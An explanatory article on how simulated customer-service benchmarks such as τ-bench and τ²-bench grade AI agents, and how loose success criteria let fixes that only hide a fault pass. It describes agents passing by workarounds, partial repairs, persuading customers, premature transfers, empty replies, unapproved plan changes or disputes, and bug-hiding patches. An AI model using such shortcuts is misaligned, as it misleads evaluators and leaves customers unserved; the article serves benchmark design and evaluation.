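# Success criteria in simulated customer-service benchmarks, and how to keep fixes that only hide the fault from passing

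## How a simulated customer-service test decides pass or fail

A simulated customer-service benchmark tests AI agents on an imitation of the work of a company's support desk. The agent operates the company's software and talks to a customer, who is played by another language model following a written script. When the conversation ends, a program marks the run as passed or failed. Researchers, model developers and companies that buy such agents use the resulting scores to compare models.

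The success criterion is the complete rule the program uses to decide whether a run passes or fails. Suppose a customer reports that her phone shows "No Service". That is the symptom, and the fault behind it might be a loose SIM card or airplane mode. An agent can sometimes make the symptom disappear, or talk the customer into ending the conversation, without fixing the fault. Whether that run passes depends on the success criterion.

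### The parts of a run

Much of current practice goes back to τ-bench (read "tau-bench"), which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched in June 2024. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) set up two invented companies, or domains: an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each domain has a database of customers and their orders or reservations, and small programs, called tools, that the agent uses to read or change it. A policy document tells the agent what the company allows. The tools enforce some of these rules, for example by returning an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Other rules are only in the document. The airline's baggage allowance, for instance, depends on membership status and cabin class, but the agent itself has to enter how many bags the customer must pay for.

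For example, in one retail task the simulated customer plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy permits only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei cannot do both. In that case, according to the script, she prefers whichever option saves her more money, and she wants to know the saving either way. The script also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

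A successful run goes roughly like this. The model playing Mei opens with the request. The agent looks up the order, finds that returning the bottle would save 54.04 and the exchange 41.64, and tells Mei both figures. Mei chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the credit card for the refund, and the tool changes the order in the database. Mei has no further request, so the model playing her ends the conversation by sending a reserved stop marker. Throughout the run, the agent never sees Mei's script, and Mei sees only the agent's messages, not its tool calls.

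Now the grader takes over. Along with the script, the benchmark's authors recorded a reference solution, the tool calls that solve the task; here it is the single call that returns the bottle. They also recorded the facts that the agent must state. The grader computes

r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the end state, the contents of the database when the conversation is over, is identical to the one that the reference solution leads to. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, in this case the character strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle and mentions only one of the figures gets 1 × 0 = 0. So does an agent that states both figures and returns the wrong item. There is no partial credit. On the other hand, the agent may read as many records as it likes and phrase its messages as it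 likes.

This comparison works only if each task has exactly one right end state. To meet this condition, Yao and colleagues wrote a script, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, removed any ambiguity they found, and repeated the process. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every task on which the agent rarely or never succeeded.

The correct end state depends on both the policy and what the customer wants. In an airline example, a customer wants to switch a basic-economy flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The policy forbids changes to basic-economy tickets but permits cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the customer booked 21 hours ago. The agent should therefore refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. If the customer had called four hours later, the policy would have ruled out cancellation too.

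Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run. They give the example of an agent that issues a return before the customer has explicitly agreed to it. This breaks the policy but leaves the database in the same state as if the agent had waited.

### Repeating the run

A support desk handles the same request many times, and an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time because the customer phrased things differently. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. Pass^k falls as k grows, unlike the pass@k that code-generation benchmarks usually report, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds and therefore rises with k.

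To estimate pass^k for one task, run it n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Take two hypothetical agents and two tasks, with four runs of each task:

| | Task A | Task B | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 58% | 50% |
| Agent Y | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

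Four runs of a task make six different pairs. Agent Y succeeds in three of the four runs on each task, so three of the six pairs contain no failure and its pass^2 is 50%. For agent X, six of the six pairs contain no failure on task A and one of the six on task B, which averages to 58%. Both agents have the same pass^1, the ordinary success rate, but only agent X can do one of the two tasks dependably.

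The gap between pass^1 and pass^8 was wide for the models of 2024. The best of them, gpt-4o, had a pass^1 of about 61% in retail but a pass^8 of only about 25%. Its pass^1 in the airline domain was about 35%.

Pass^k measures whether an agent passes a task on all k attempts, but not whether those passes are correct. If the success criterion passes a bad run and the agent repeats the same bad behavior every time, pass^k is 100%.

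### A customer with tools

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything, which suits refunds and rebookings but not technical support, where the customer has to restart the phone herself. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer her own tools and adds a third domain, telecom, built around them.

The customer now holds a simulated phone, with 15 tools that read its condition and 15 that change it. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records. It can enable roaming on the customer's line, but it has to get the customer to switch airplane mode on or off and report what the status bar shows afterwards. A generator built 2,285 tasks by combining small standard faults, and the domain uses a sample of 114 of them.

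Barres and colleagues found that success rates were around 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide the customer than when it operated all the tools itself. In the normal setting, where the agent works through the customer, models from early 2025 had success rates of 34% (gpt-4.1), 42% (o4-mini) and 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

For the success criterion the change has a further consequence. A fault can now sit on the customer's phone, in which case the company's records may be entirely in order while the phone still has no signal. Comparing those records with a reference would prove nothing. Barres and colleagues list five kinds of check, from which the authors of a task can choose:

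- A database check compares the end state of the database with the expected one, as in τ-bench.
- A status assertion runs an assertion function, a small program that tests one stated property of the end state, such as whether the phone's service is connected.
- A natural-language assertion tests the record of the conversation against a plain sentence, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem.
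- A communicated-information check searches the agent's messages for required facts, again as in τ-bench.
- Action matching requires every tool call of the reference solution to occur somewhere in the run.

The meaning of the score depends on which of these checks a test uses. Telecom uses only assertion functions, so it doesn't score what the agent said to the customer or how the phone came to work. An agent that finds the repair by luck passes just like one that understood the problem. Action matching, by contrast, fails an agent that repaired the fault by a sound method missing from the recorded actions.

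### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a run that the program marks as passed although the agent did not do the task properly. A false fail is a run that it marks as failed although the agent did everything properly. These terms describe individual runs. Describing faults in the benchmark itself requires another distinction, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of points to verify before trusting a benchmark's scores, is based on this distinction.

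Zhu and colleagues define two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task should measure. Outcome validity means that the check returns a positive result if and only if the agent has succeeded at the task. Task validity fails if the task contains a shortcut that lets an agent succeed without the capability, or if the task is impossible even for an agent that has it. Outcome validity fails if the check accepts a failed attempt or rejects a successful one.

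The task of handling Mei Davis's return would lack task validity if an agent could get the bottle returned and state both figures without working out what the policy permits. Its success criterion already lacks outcome validity, as its authors admit, because it passes an agent that never asked Mei to confirm.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven and outcome validity flaws in seven. In τ-bench, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. The closest parallel to a hidden fault in customer service is in SWE-bench-Verified, a software benchmark that asks agents to repair reported bugs and then tests the repaired code. Some patches pass the tests even though the bug is still there. According to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong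 because of this error.

False fails get less attention than false passes, but they were common in the early airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, part of a public leaderboard for agents, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions. An agent that follows the policy will always fail a task whose answer key violates it. Princeton now bases its main results on the other 26 tasks.

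### Versions and current scores

Because of such errors, a score means little unless the reader knows which version of the tasks was used. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, December 2025) tested agents on a corrected set, τ-Bench Verified, and reported that GPT-5 and Claude 4 had further room to improve once the flaws were removed.

Sierra dates τ²-bench to 11 June 2025 and the current version, τ³-bench, to 18 March 2026. The new version adds live voice conversations and a banking domain where the agent must find the applicable policy among 698 documents. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement also confirms a broad set of corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them from outside audits, particularly Amazon's, and several from Anthropic, but gives no total. Future AGI, a software vendor, counts more than 75 fixes, while systems-analysis.ru's *Τ-bench* article, citing a Sierra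 technical note, lists corrections to 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks. The two counts are compatible if telecom accounts for the rest, but both are second-hand.

The corrections alone raised the airline pass^1 by roughly 14 to 20 percentage points on the models that Sierra reran, according to systems-analysis.ru. If that is accurate, airline scores from 2024 or 2025 and scores from the corrected tasks measure different things, and plotting them on the same line would be misleading. Harbor's *tau3-bench* package, a version for running the benchmark in a standard format, contains 375 tasks across the four domains.

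The leading models now score close to the maximum on the three older domains. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* post of May 2026 says that they routinely exceed 80% pass^1 there. For telecom, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* table lists Claude Opus 4.6 first at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, though the developers reported these scores themselves and nobody has independently verified them. One task out of 114 is worth 0.9 percentage points, more than twice the gap between those two models, so a single task with a bad success criterion could change the ranking.

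Models have more room to improve on the banking tasks. When these appeared in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%; by May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* page, which reports independent runs, now lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Its test conditions may differ from Sierra's, so the rise since May is only approximate. Sierra observed that many models carry out the expected actions correctly and then add something the customer never approved, such as a fraud dispute on top of a card replacement. The extra dispute is enough to fail the run because success depends on the state of the bank's database.

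Sierra has since used the same kind of test in hyper-τ-bench, where an AI system builds the customer-service agent. The finished agent then faces simulated customers and checks that its builder never saw. The best configuration Sierra tested, Claude Opus 5 working alone, produced agents that passed 23.9% of tasks. When the same class of model worked with a well-informed engineer, its agents passed 82.2%.

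## How a loose success condition lets the fault remain

A customer who contacts a support desk describes a symptom, and the agent has to find the cause. If the success criterion tests only for the symptom, an agent can pass by removing it without fixing the cause.

### Faults, symptoms and repairs

Suppose a customer's mobile internet has stopped working and web pages won't load. She has used up her monthly data, so the phone company has cut off the connection. Her phone is also running a slow VPN, a service that sends internet traffic through an intermediate server. There are two faults, one in the company's records and one on the phone, and she may not know about either.

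A workaround gives the customer another way to do what she wanted but leaves the faults in place. If the agent has her connect to her home Wi-Fi, web pages load again, but her mobile connection still won't work when she leaves the house. A partial repair removes only some of the faults. Adding data to her line restores the connection, but the VPN keeps it slow. A full repair removes both faults.

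Barres and colleagues build the tasks in τ²-bench's telecom domain by combining small components. Each component has initialization functions that break something, solution functions that repair it, and assertion functions. A task's faults are the things its initialization functions broke, so every run starts with a complete list of them, which a real support desk rarely has.

All 114 telecom tasks leave room for a partial repair, because each combines at least two such components. Sixty-three combine four or more, and six combine nine. Even a single fault can take more than one step to repair. If the company has suspended a line over an unpaid bill, the customer has to pay, the agent has to lift the suspension, and the customer then has to restart the phone before the repair is complete.

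Whether a partial repair removes the symptom depends on how the faults combine. In one published example, the phone is in airplane mode and has a loose SIM card, and either fault alone causes "No Service". After the simulated customer turns airplane mode off, the status bar still shows no signal until they reseat the card. The signal's return is therefore good evidence that both faults have been fixed.

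The customer with the slow VPN has two faults, and the first hides the second. While her data allowance is used up, her phone has no connection, so she can't notice that the VPN is slow. Once the agent adds data, web pages load, and she may well be content with a connection much slower than it should be.

### Ending the complaint without a repair

A symptom-suppressing fix is an action that removes or hides the symptom, or ends the complaint, while at least one fault remains. The most obvious example is switching the customer to another connection. The simulated phone in τ²-bench has a tool that turns on Wi-Fi, which gets around almost any mobile data fault. It also has a tool for Wi-Fi Calling, which carries phone calls over Wi-Fi when the cellular signal is weak.

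An agent can also repair one of several faults and stop. This is harder to recognize from the conversation, because the customer truthfully reports an improvement.

Offering a credit or a voucher may end the complaint without fixing its cause. Under the benchmark's airline policy, the agent may not bring up compensation unless the customer asks for it. If an eligible customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel the reservation, the agent may offer a certificate worth $50 per passenger, but only after confirming the facts and making the change or cancellation. The certificate therefore cannot replace the remedy. In telecom, the customer's record includes the goodwill credit she has used this year, but the policy has no procedure for granting more.

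The agent could also persuade the customer that nothing is wrong, for instance by telling her that a mediocre speed is normal. The telecom policy rules this out by classing any speed below "excellent" as slow. It similarly requires the agent to check that a bill's status has changed to paid before telling the customer that her payment has gone through.

Finally, the agent can transfer the customer to a human, which ends the conversation and leaves the fault for someone else to fix. The policy requires this when the customer has locked the SIM card with a wrong PIN or when a suspended line's contract has expired. Otherwise, the agent must try every possible remedy first.

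A check of the phone alone gives the same result for a justified transfer as for giving up, since a locked SIM stays locked either way. The *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unsigned website that describes the benchmark's public code, counts 32 telecom tasks in which a transfer is the expected outcome. According to the website, the program checks both the end state and whether the agent called the transfer tool in those tasks. This conflicts with Barres and colleagues' statement that telecom uses only assertion functions, but the code may have changed since they wrote the paper.

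Persuading the customer, promising her a credit and transferring her don't change the phone, so they can pass only if the criterion relies on her satisfaction or on the conversation having ended. Switching to Wi-Fi and making partial repairs change the phone or the company's records, so they can also get past a program that inspects the end state.

Sierra presents inspection of the end state as a strength of τ²-bench because every completed task has a measurable effect on the simulated environment, such as a changed setting or a resolved error, and nobody has to grade the run subjectively. This is an advantage over asking a language model to judge the run. But connecting a phone to Wi-Fi also changes a setting, even if its mobile data still doesn't work. The criterion therefore has to test for the specific change that a repair makes, which takes some care to identify.

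### When a criterion is too loose or too strict

Two definitions make the requirement precise. The terms are not standard in the field. Let

- R be the set of end states that the agent and the customer can reach with the tools available to them,
- F(s) be the number of faults that remain in end state s,
- L be the set of end states that respect the customer's limits, such as a refusal to change her plan, and
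- P(s) be true if the success criterion passes end state s.

A success condition lets a fix that only hides the fault pass if the agent can reach a state that meets the condition while some of the fault remains. The condition is too strict if it rejects a reachable state that is legitimate and free of the fault.

A success criterion can be too loose and too strict at once. Suppose a run passes if the phone's status bar shows "5G". A phone with a slow VPN can show 5G, so a fix that only hides the fault can pass. The criterion also fails a fully repaired phone that happens to connect over 4G.

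The restriction to reachable states matters because a new tool can make a harmless criterion too loose. A criterion that would accept a Wi-Fi connection does no harm if the simulated phone has no Wi-Fi. If developers later add a Wi-Fi tool, the same criterion, unchanged, would start to pass fixes that only hide the fault. Any tool that changes the phone or the company's records might create a way to pass that the task's writers didn't consider.

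The first definition doesn't cover every false pass. Suppose the agent removes all the faults by moving the customer to a more expensive plan that she has refused. A criterion that accepts this outcome passes a bad run, even though no fault was suppressed. A sound criterion therefore needs to check that the agent respected the customer's limits as well as that the faults are gone.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist has three items for benchmarks that compare states. The expected result should include every state that an agent can reach by succeeding, so that the check isn't too strict. The check should cover irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, which would catch an unwanted change of plan. The expected result should also be complex enough that a trivial modification can't produce it.

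When Barres and colleagues generate tasks, they guard against partial repairs by verifying that each task remains unresolved until all its solution functions have run. This check is valuable, but how much it proves depends on which unfinished states they tested. Running a solution's n separate steps in the recorded order produces n unfinished states, including the starting state. But the agent might carry out any incomplete selection of the steps, and there are 2ⁿ − 1 of those. For four steps, there are 4 unfinished states along the recorded path and 15 incomplete selections. They don't specify which of these they checked.

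Replaying the solution functions can't detect a workaround that uses a different tool. For example, turning on Wi-Fi isn't part of the solution to a mobile-data fault, so it never occurs in the replay. The customer's script or the assertions have to rule it out.

The number of false passes depends on the agents being tested as well as on what the criterion accepts. An agent that always makes a full repair gets the same score whether or not the criterion accepts suppression, but an agent that tends to stop at the first improvement scores higher under the looser criterion.

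### How the phone's settings affect the speed test

In the benchmark's mobile-data tasks, the customer considers the problem solved when a speed test returns "excellent". A check can detect a fault only if the fault changes its result, so whether this is a good condition depends on what the speed test measures. In a code-testing example from Zhu and colleagues, the function relu(x) returns zero for every negative number, so a test that uses only negative inputs shows almost nothing about whether a program computes it correctly. Similarly, a test of whether the phone has any connection shows nothing about the VPN.

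The telecom policy describes the following faults in mobile data:

| Fault | Location | Effect on mobile data | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane mode is on | Phone | No connection | Turn it off |
| Mobile data is off | Phone | No connection | Turn it on |
| Customer is abroad and roaming is off | Phone | No connection | Turn it on |
| Customer is abroad and the line lacks roaming | Company's records | No connection | Enable it, free of charge |
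| Data allowance is used up | Company's records | No connection | Add up to 2 GB, or change the plan |
| Data Saver is on | Phone | Can reduce speed | Turn it off |
| VPN performs poorly | Phone | Can reduce speed significantly | Disconnect it |
| Phone prefers 2G or 3G | Phone | Can reduce speed significantly | Allow 4G and 5G |

The speed test should return "no connection" when mobile data is unavailable. Otherwise it grades the connection "very poor", "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". The first five faults cut the connection, and the last three can lower the grade.

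The condition requires the top grade, "excellent", because if "good" were sufficient, an agent could leave behind any fault that lowers the result by only one grade. Requiring "excellent" ensures that no fault remains, provided each fault alone lowers the result below that grade. The policy is clear that old network modes and bad VPNs do, but vaguer about Data Saver, which "can affect data speeds". The policy is also only a description, and the phone's code determines what the test returns. Barres and colleagues had a language model draft the policy from the finished tasks, then refined it by hand. Their check that a task stays unresolved until all its solution functions have run is better evidence that the grade responds to each fault.

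Wi-Fi is a harder case because the policy introduces the speed test as a measure of the "current internet connection speed". On a real phone that would include Wi-Fi, so a fast home network would give an excellent result even if mobile data still didn't work. But the simulated test should return "no connection" whenever mobile data is unavailable, which implies that it measures only the mobile connection. According to the *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, the task in which mobile data is off ends by asserting that mobile data is enabled and that the speed test is excellent. An agent that only connects the phone to Wi-Fi fails the first assertion, whatever the speed test measures.

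### The mobile-data script

Barres and colleagues print the full script for one of these tasks. The simulated customer, John Smith, is at home in the United States without Wi-Fi. His mobile data either stops working or is very slow, and he wants excellent internet speed on his phone. He will consider the issue resolved when a speed test returns excellent speed. He is willing to add 2.0 GB of data to his line if necessary but doesn't want to change his plan. If a suggestion doesn't help immediately, he still follows the agent's guidance, and he expresses mild frustration after the first failure.

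Each of these clauses prevents a problem. The symptom description covers both kinds of fault in the table, those that cut the connection and those that slow it down, so John can give the same complaint in many tasks without revealing which faults his phone has.

The resolution condition prevents partial repairs and persuasion from counting as success. Suppose the agent adds data and the speed test then returns "fair". John has his internet back, but his condition isn't met, and the agent can't meet it by arguing that "fair" is good enough. The condition is also reasonable for the agent, because its own policy tells it when to continue, even if John doesn't mention his standard.

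John has no Wi-Fi network to join, so an agent can't switch him to Wi-Fi instead of fixing the fault, even though the tool for turning on Wi-Fi is still available. If an agent suggests the switch anyway, the simulated customer has a reason to decline. Without the clause saying he has no Wi-Fi, the model that plays him would have to improvise and might accept.

John's location determines which faults are relevant. A customer abroad may need roaming both on the phone and on the line, but John needs neither. The location also has to match the simulated environment. According to the *Explorer*, the task generator sets the customer's name, number and location there before it introduces any faults.

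John's willingness to add 2.0 GB of data keeps the task solvable. If he has used up his allowance, the policy offers two remedies, more data or a larger plan, and both cost money. Under the guidelines, the simulated customer may not invent information that isn't in the script. If the script left out his willingness to add data, John might refuse to pay, and no agent could then restore his connection within his limits.

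The amount matters too, because the policy allows an agent to add at most 2 GB. That would be enough if John were 1.5 GB over his allowance, but if he were 2.5 GB over, the only remaining repair would be the plan change that he refuses. Whoever writes such a task has to make sure that the limits in the script and the numbers in the database leave at least one repair possible.

John's refusal to change plans rules out the second remedy. This limit is harder to enforce than the others because the agent can change his plan with its own tool, without his help. If it does so without asking him, his speed test may still come back excellent, and the run fails only if the task also includes an assertion about the plan or the added data.

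The instruction about frustration keeps John in the conversation. In a task with several faults, the first repair often brings no visible improvement, and a customer who gave up at that point would cause a false fail.

Omitting such clauses is a common mistake. When Sierra audited the simulated customers in all three domains, typical problems included missing constraints and conversations that ended too early.

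### Three wordings compared

To show the effect of the wording, the table keeps the faults the same and changes only the resolution condition. Suppose John has gone 1.5 GB over his allowance and is also running a slow VPN. To test the Wi-Fi loophole, suppose too that he has Wi-Fi at home and that the script fails to exclude it. The table applies each wording literally to the end state, with a speed test that measures only the mobile connection.

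| What the agent does | Faults left | "I have internet" | "Mobile data works" | "The speed test is excellent" | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a credit and apologizes | 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Has John connect to Wi-Fi | 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Adds 2 GB, leaves the VPN on | 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Adds 2 GB, has John disconnect the VPN | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
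| Moves John to a larger plan, has him disconnect the VPN | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

"I have internet" can be true while a fault remains, either through Wi-Fi or through the partial repair. "Mobile data works" excludes Wi-Fi but still allows a connection of any speed. Every row that leaves a fault behind fails under "the speed test is excellent". If the speed test measured Wi-Fi too, the second row could still pass, and the script would depend entirely on the clause about Wi-Fi to rule it out.

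The last row passes under all three wordings. Even the strictest measurement of the connection can't show that the customer is now paying for a plan he didn't want. Detecting that requires a separate check of the company's records.

A check of the records can easily be too strict. An author who wants to prevent unwanted plan changes might require the records to be unchanged at the end of the run. That would fail the fourth row, the only correct repair, because adding 2 GB changes the record of John's line. The check has to permit the added data but forbid the new plan.

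"Mobile data works" is a good enough condition for some tasks. Picture messages need a mobile connection, but according to the policy any speed will do. If a customer only wants to send a photo, a criterion that required excellent speed could fail an agent that had repaired everything she complained about. So to judge a condition, we need to know which faults the task requires the agent to repair.

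### When the customer wants a workaround

One objection to failing every workaround is that real customers often prefer one. Someone who needs to send a file in the next five minutes would rather use Wi-Fi than spend half an hour on her phone's network settings, so the benchmark would penalize the agent for good service.

The objection is right about customers, but it doesn't justify a loose criterion. If a workaround is acceptable, the task writers should say so in the script and specify when the customer would accept it, and the criterion should pass the resulting end state. If a criterion passes workarounds by accident, a pass doesn't show whether the customer wanted the workaround or had to settle for it.

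The older domains show how to write such a script. In one retail task, the customer is flexible, but the facts of his order determine what the agent should do. Ivan Hernandez wants to remove an air purifier from a pending order. If that is impossible, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. The shop's policy lets the agent change an item's options but not remove the item, so Ivan has to fall back on cancellation. Refunds for cancelled orders go to the original payment method, so the agent should cancel Ivan's order only if he paid with a gift card.

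In one airline script, Sophia Silva wants to book a flight for herself and a second passenger and will pay up to $500. If the price is higher, and only then, her fallback is to travel alone. An agent that books one seat when two would have cost $450 has given her a result she would accept only if two seats cost more than $500.

The same approach would work for the phone. Suppose a script allows Wi-Fi as a stopgap, but only if the agent can't restore mobile data during the conversation. The criterion should then pass a run in either of two cases:

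1. No fault remains and the end state respects the customer's limits.
2. No such end state is reachable, and the customer has the workaround that the script permits.

The second case must include the reachability test, or an agent could send every customer straight to Wi-Fi without attempting a repair. The definition of suppression also needs a small change, because this criterion is meant to pass some states in which a fault remains. In such tasks, F(s) should count only the faults that, under the script, the customer still wants the agent to repair.

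Some workarounds need no special permission. An agent may suggest Wi-Fi so that the customer can send her file, then repair the mobile connection, leaving her phone on Wi-Fi with no faults. This run should pass, and it does under a criterion that tests the mobile connection. A criterion that compared every setting on the phone with a reference would be too strict, because it would fail the run for the Wi-Fi setting.

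Benchmark designers partly decide whether a fix counts as a repair or a workaround. In τ²-bench, the remedy for a slow VPN is to disconnect it. That is a full repair for a customer who switched it on by mistake, but it replaces one problem with another for a customer who needs the VPN to reach her employer's network, and the simulated phone has no tool for making a VPN faster. The policy also has the agent ask the customer to turn off Wi-Fi Calling because it can interfere with picture messages, but this would be a poor solution for someone with weak signal at home. John's script gives no sign that he needs a VPN, so disconnecting it counts as a repair for him. If he did need it, the designers would have to add that need to the script, and then either provide a way to repair the VPN or accept a transfer as the right outcome.

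## The simulated customer's judgement that the problem is solved

The resolution condition is only a sentence in a script, and a language model has to decide when it is met. In τ²-bench, that model plays the customer, and its decision ends the conversation. The program then grades the state of the phone and the company's records at that moment.

### How the customer ends a conversation

Barres and colleagues give the simulated customer three reserved markers. The customer sends the stop marker once the conversation has achieved the goal in the script, the transfer marker when the agent hands them over to someone else, and the out-of-scope marker when the script doesn't contain enough information to continue. Under the guidelines, the customer should otherwise keep talking.

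In the task with the loose SIM card and airplane mode, the customer is to consider the issue resolved when the status bar shows a signal. If the customer turns off airplane mode, thanks the agent and ends the conversation, the card is still loose and the run fails, although the agent might have asked about the card in its next message. Similarly, in one of the retail runs, the agent asked for a final confirmation before changing an order, and the customer said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the change.

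The simulated customer can also make the opposite error and keep complaining after a full repair, for example when the card is back in place and the signal has returned. The agent will then probably continue down its troubleshooting list. Several of the phone's tools are switches, so a second request to toggle airplane mode would turn it back on and break a working phone. In the airline or shop tasks, one unnecessary change to the records would stop them matching the reference solution. A short delay does no harm, as in the published run of the SIM card task, where the customer reports a full signal but stops only after the agent says goodbye.

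Other researchers have revised the customer's prompt mostly to keep the customer from stopping too early. *InfoPO* (2026), a paper on training agents that work with users, includes telecom guidelines, rewritten after an analysis of failures, that tell the customer not to stop at a "good" speed test when the script requires "excellent". *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on the language model, describes a similar adjustment for telecom and retail. Its telecom customer may not send the transfer marker until the agent has clearly announced the transfer. Both changes are reasonable, but they change the test, so anyone comparing self-reported telecom scores needs to know which customer prompt each developer used.

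### Why the customer has to read the phone

If the model playing the customer had no phone to check, it would have to make up what happens when airplane mode is turned off, and the most cooperative answer would be that everything now works. Barres and colleagues therefore keep the phone's state in a database that the customer can see only through tools. Under the guidelines, the customer must not invent tool results and must base its answers on what the tools return.

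In the published run, the agent asks about airplane mode and signal bars. The customer calls a tool, which shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid, and tells the agent that airplane mode is on and there are no bars. The customer reports both the missing signal and its later return from the status bar in the tools' output.

The customer may call a tool only when the agent asks, and performs one action at a time. This leaves the diagnosis to the agent, since a customer free to look through every setting might find the loose card without the agent's help.

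A reading can also go out of date. Some repairs happen in the company's records, such as enabling roaming on the line, and the customer sees no change until they look at the phone again. The script for the SIM card task therefore says that if a tool call doesn't return updated status information, the customer might need to make another one. Without this line, a customer could keep reporting "No Signal" from a repaired phone. The line conflicts slightly with the rule against unrequested tool calls, and the mobile-data script that Barres and colleagues print leaves it out. In the mobile-data task, a customer who follows the guidelines has to wait for the agent to request a speed test.

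These rules are only instructions to a language model, and models break them. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven models play the customer on 375 tasks from the current benchmark, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. In one telecom run, the customer announced that a picture message had gone through ("Oh! It worked!") although the last relevant check had failed. In another, the customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode but didn't call the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. That run passed, so either airplane mode was turned off later or the assertions didn't depend on it.

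Jain and Sandhu also compared the customers' tool calls with the changes the task required them to make on the phone. In 54 of 658 telecom runs, at least one required change was missing. A language model that separately graded the customers' conduct found nothing wrong in 23 of those 54 runs. A grader that mainly reads the conversation can evidently fail to notice that the customer skipped a required action.

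### Satisfaction ends the run but shouldn't award the pass

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, argues that a simulated user is part of the measuring instrument because its behavior affects the result. In telecom, Barres and colleagues limit that effect by letting the customer end the conversation but using assertion functions to decide whether the task passes. If the stop marker counted as a pass, the customer with the imaginary picture message would have passed a phone that couldn't send picture messages.

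The simulated customer still influences the score by choosing when the agent is graded. Jain and Sandhu use "goal deviation" to describe a customer stopping early, abandoning the goal, or accepting a forbidden or insufficient outcome. They found 134 such failures, and the agent's pass rate was about 52 percentage points lower when one occurred. Difficult tasks may produce both more deviation and more failed repairs, so the customer may not be responsible for the whole gap. But a lower pass rate is what one would expect if the final check usually catches an unfinished repair and counts it against the agent.

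For the same reason, the script and the grader have to use the same condition. In the SIM card task, the customer waits for a signal in the status bar, and the assertion requires the phone's service to be "connected". These are worded differently, but on this phone they become true at the same time. Barres and colleagues also run the tasks without a customer, giving the agent a ticket that repeats the condition from the script.

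In John's mobile-data problem, if the script accepted a "good" speed test but the assertion required "excellent", John would leave satisfied while the VPN was still running, and the agent would fail despite meeting the only standard he had stated. If the script required "excellent" but the assertion required only working mobile data, an agent could add data, give up on the VPN, transfer John to a human and still pass, leaving a fault unfixed and John unhappy. A task generator could avoid both mismatches by producing the script's success criterion and the assertion from a single definition.

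### How often simulated customers make mistakes

Barres and colleagues checked conversations in which gpt-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. Two annotators reviewed each one, using the guidelines, the script, the tool descriptions and the full record. They looked for turns in which the customer broke the guidelines, departed from the script, misused a tool or continued the conversation unnaturally. An error was critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task and benign if it didn't.

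| | Airline (100 conversations) | Retail (50) | Telecom (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules of turn-taking or dialogue flow | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Invented or misstated a detail | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Left out an instruction from the script | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Ended the conversation too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| All errors | 47 (47%) | 20 (40%) | 8 (16%) |
| Critical errors | 13 (13%) | 6 (12%) | 3 (6%) |

The original table of totals lists three critical errors for telecom, and the paper's text twice gives the rate as 6%. The table's caption says there were none, which is probably a mistake.

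Telecom clearly has fewer errors overall, but the evidence that it has fewer critical errors is much weaker, because three in 50 and six in 50 could easily differ by chance. The telecom result is also less reassuring for a resolution condition, because the only type of error that was more common in telecom was ending the conversation too early. This happened in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 2% in airline and 6% in retail.

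In all eight telecom cases, the agent offered a transfer, and the customer accepted and sent the transfer marker before the agent could call the transfer tool. None of the 50 customers stopped because they wrongly believed the phone was working. Barres and colleagues count this error as critical only when it prevents a transfer the task expects. That criterion makes sense only if the grader also checks for the transfer call, which supports the *Banking Data And Task Explorer*'s account of those tasks.

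Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to the phone and its tools, which constrain what the customer can do. That is plausible, but telecom also has different problems, generated tasks and simpler requests. A customer who wants a signal has less to forget than one who must keep track of two passengers, a price limit and a certificate. Isolating the effect of the tools would require running the same tasks with and without them.

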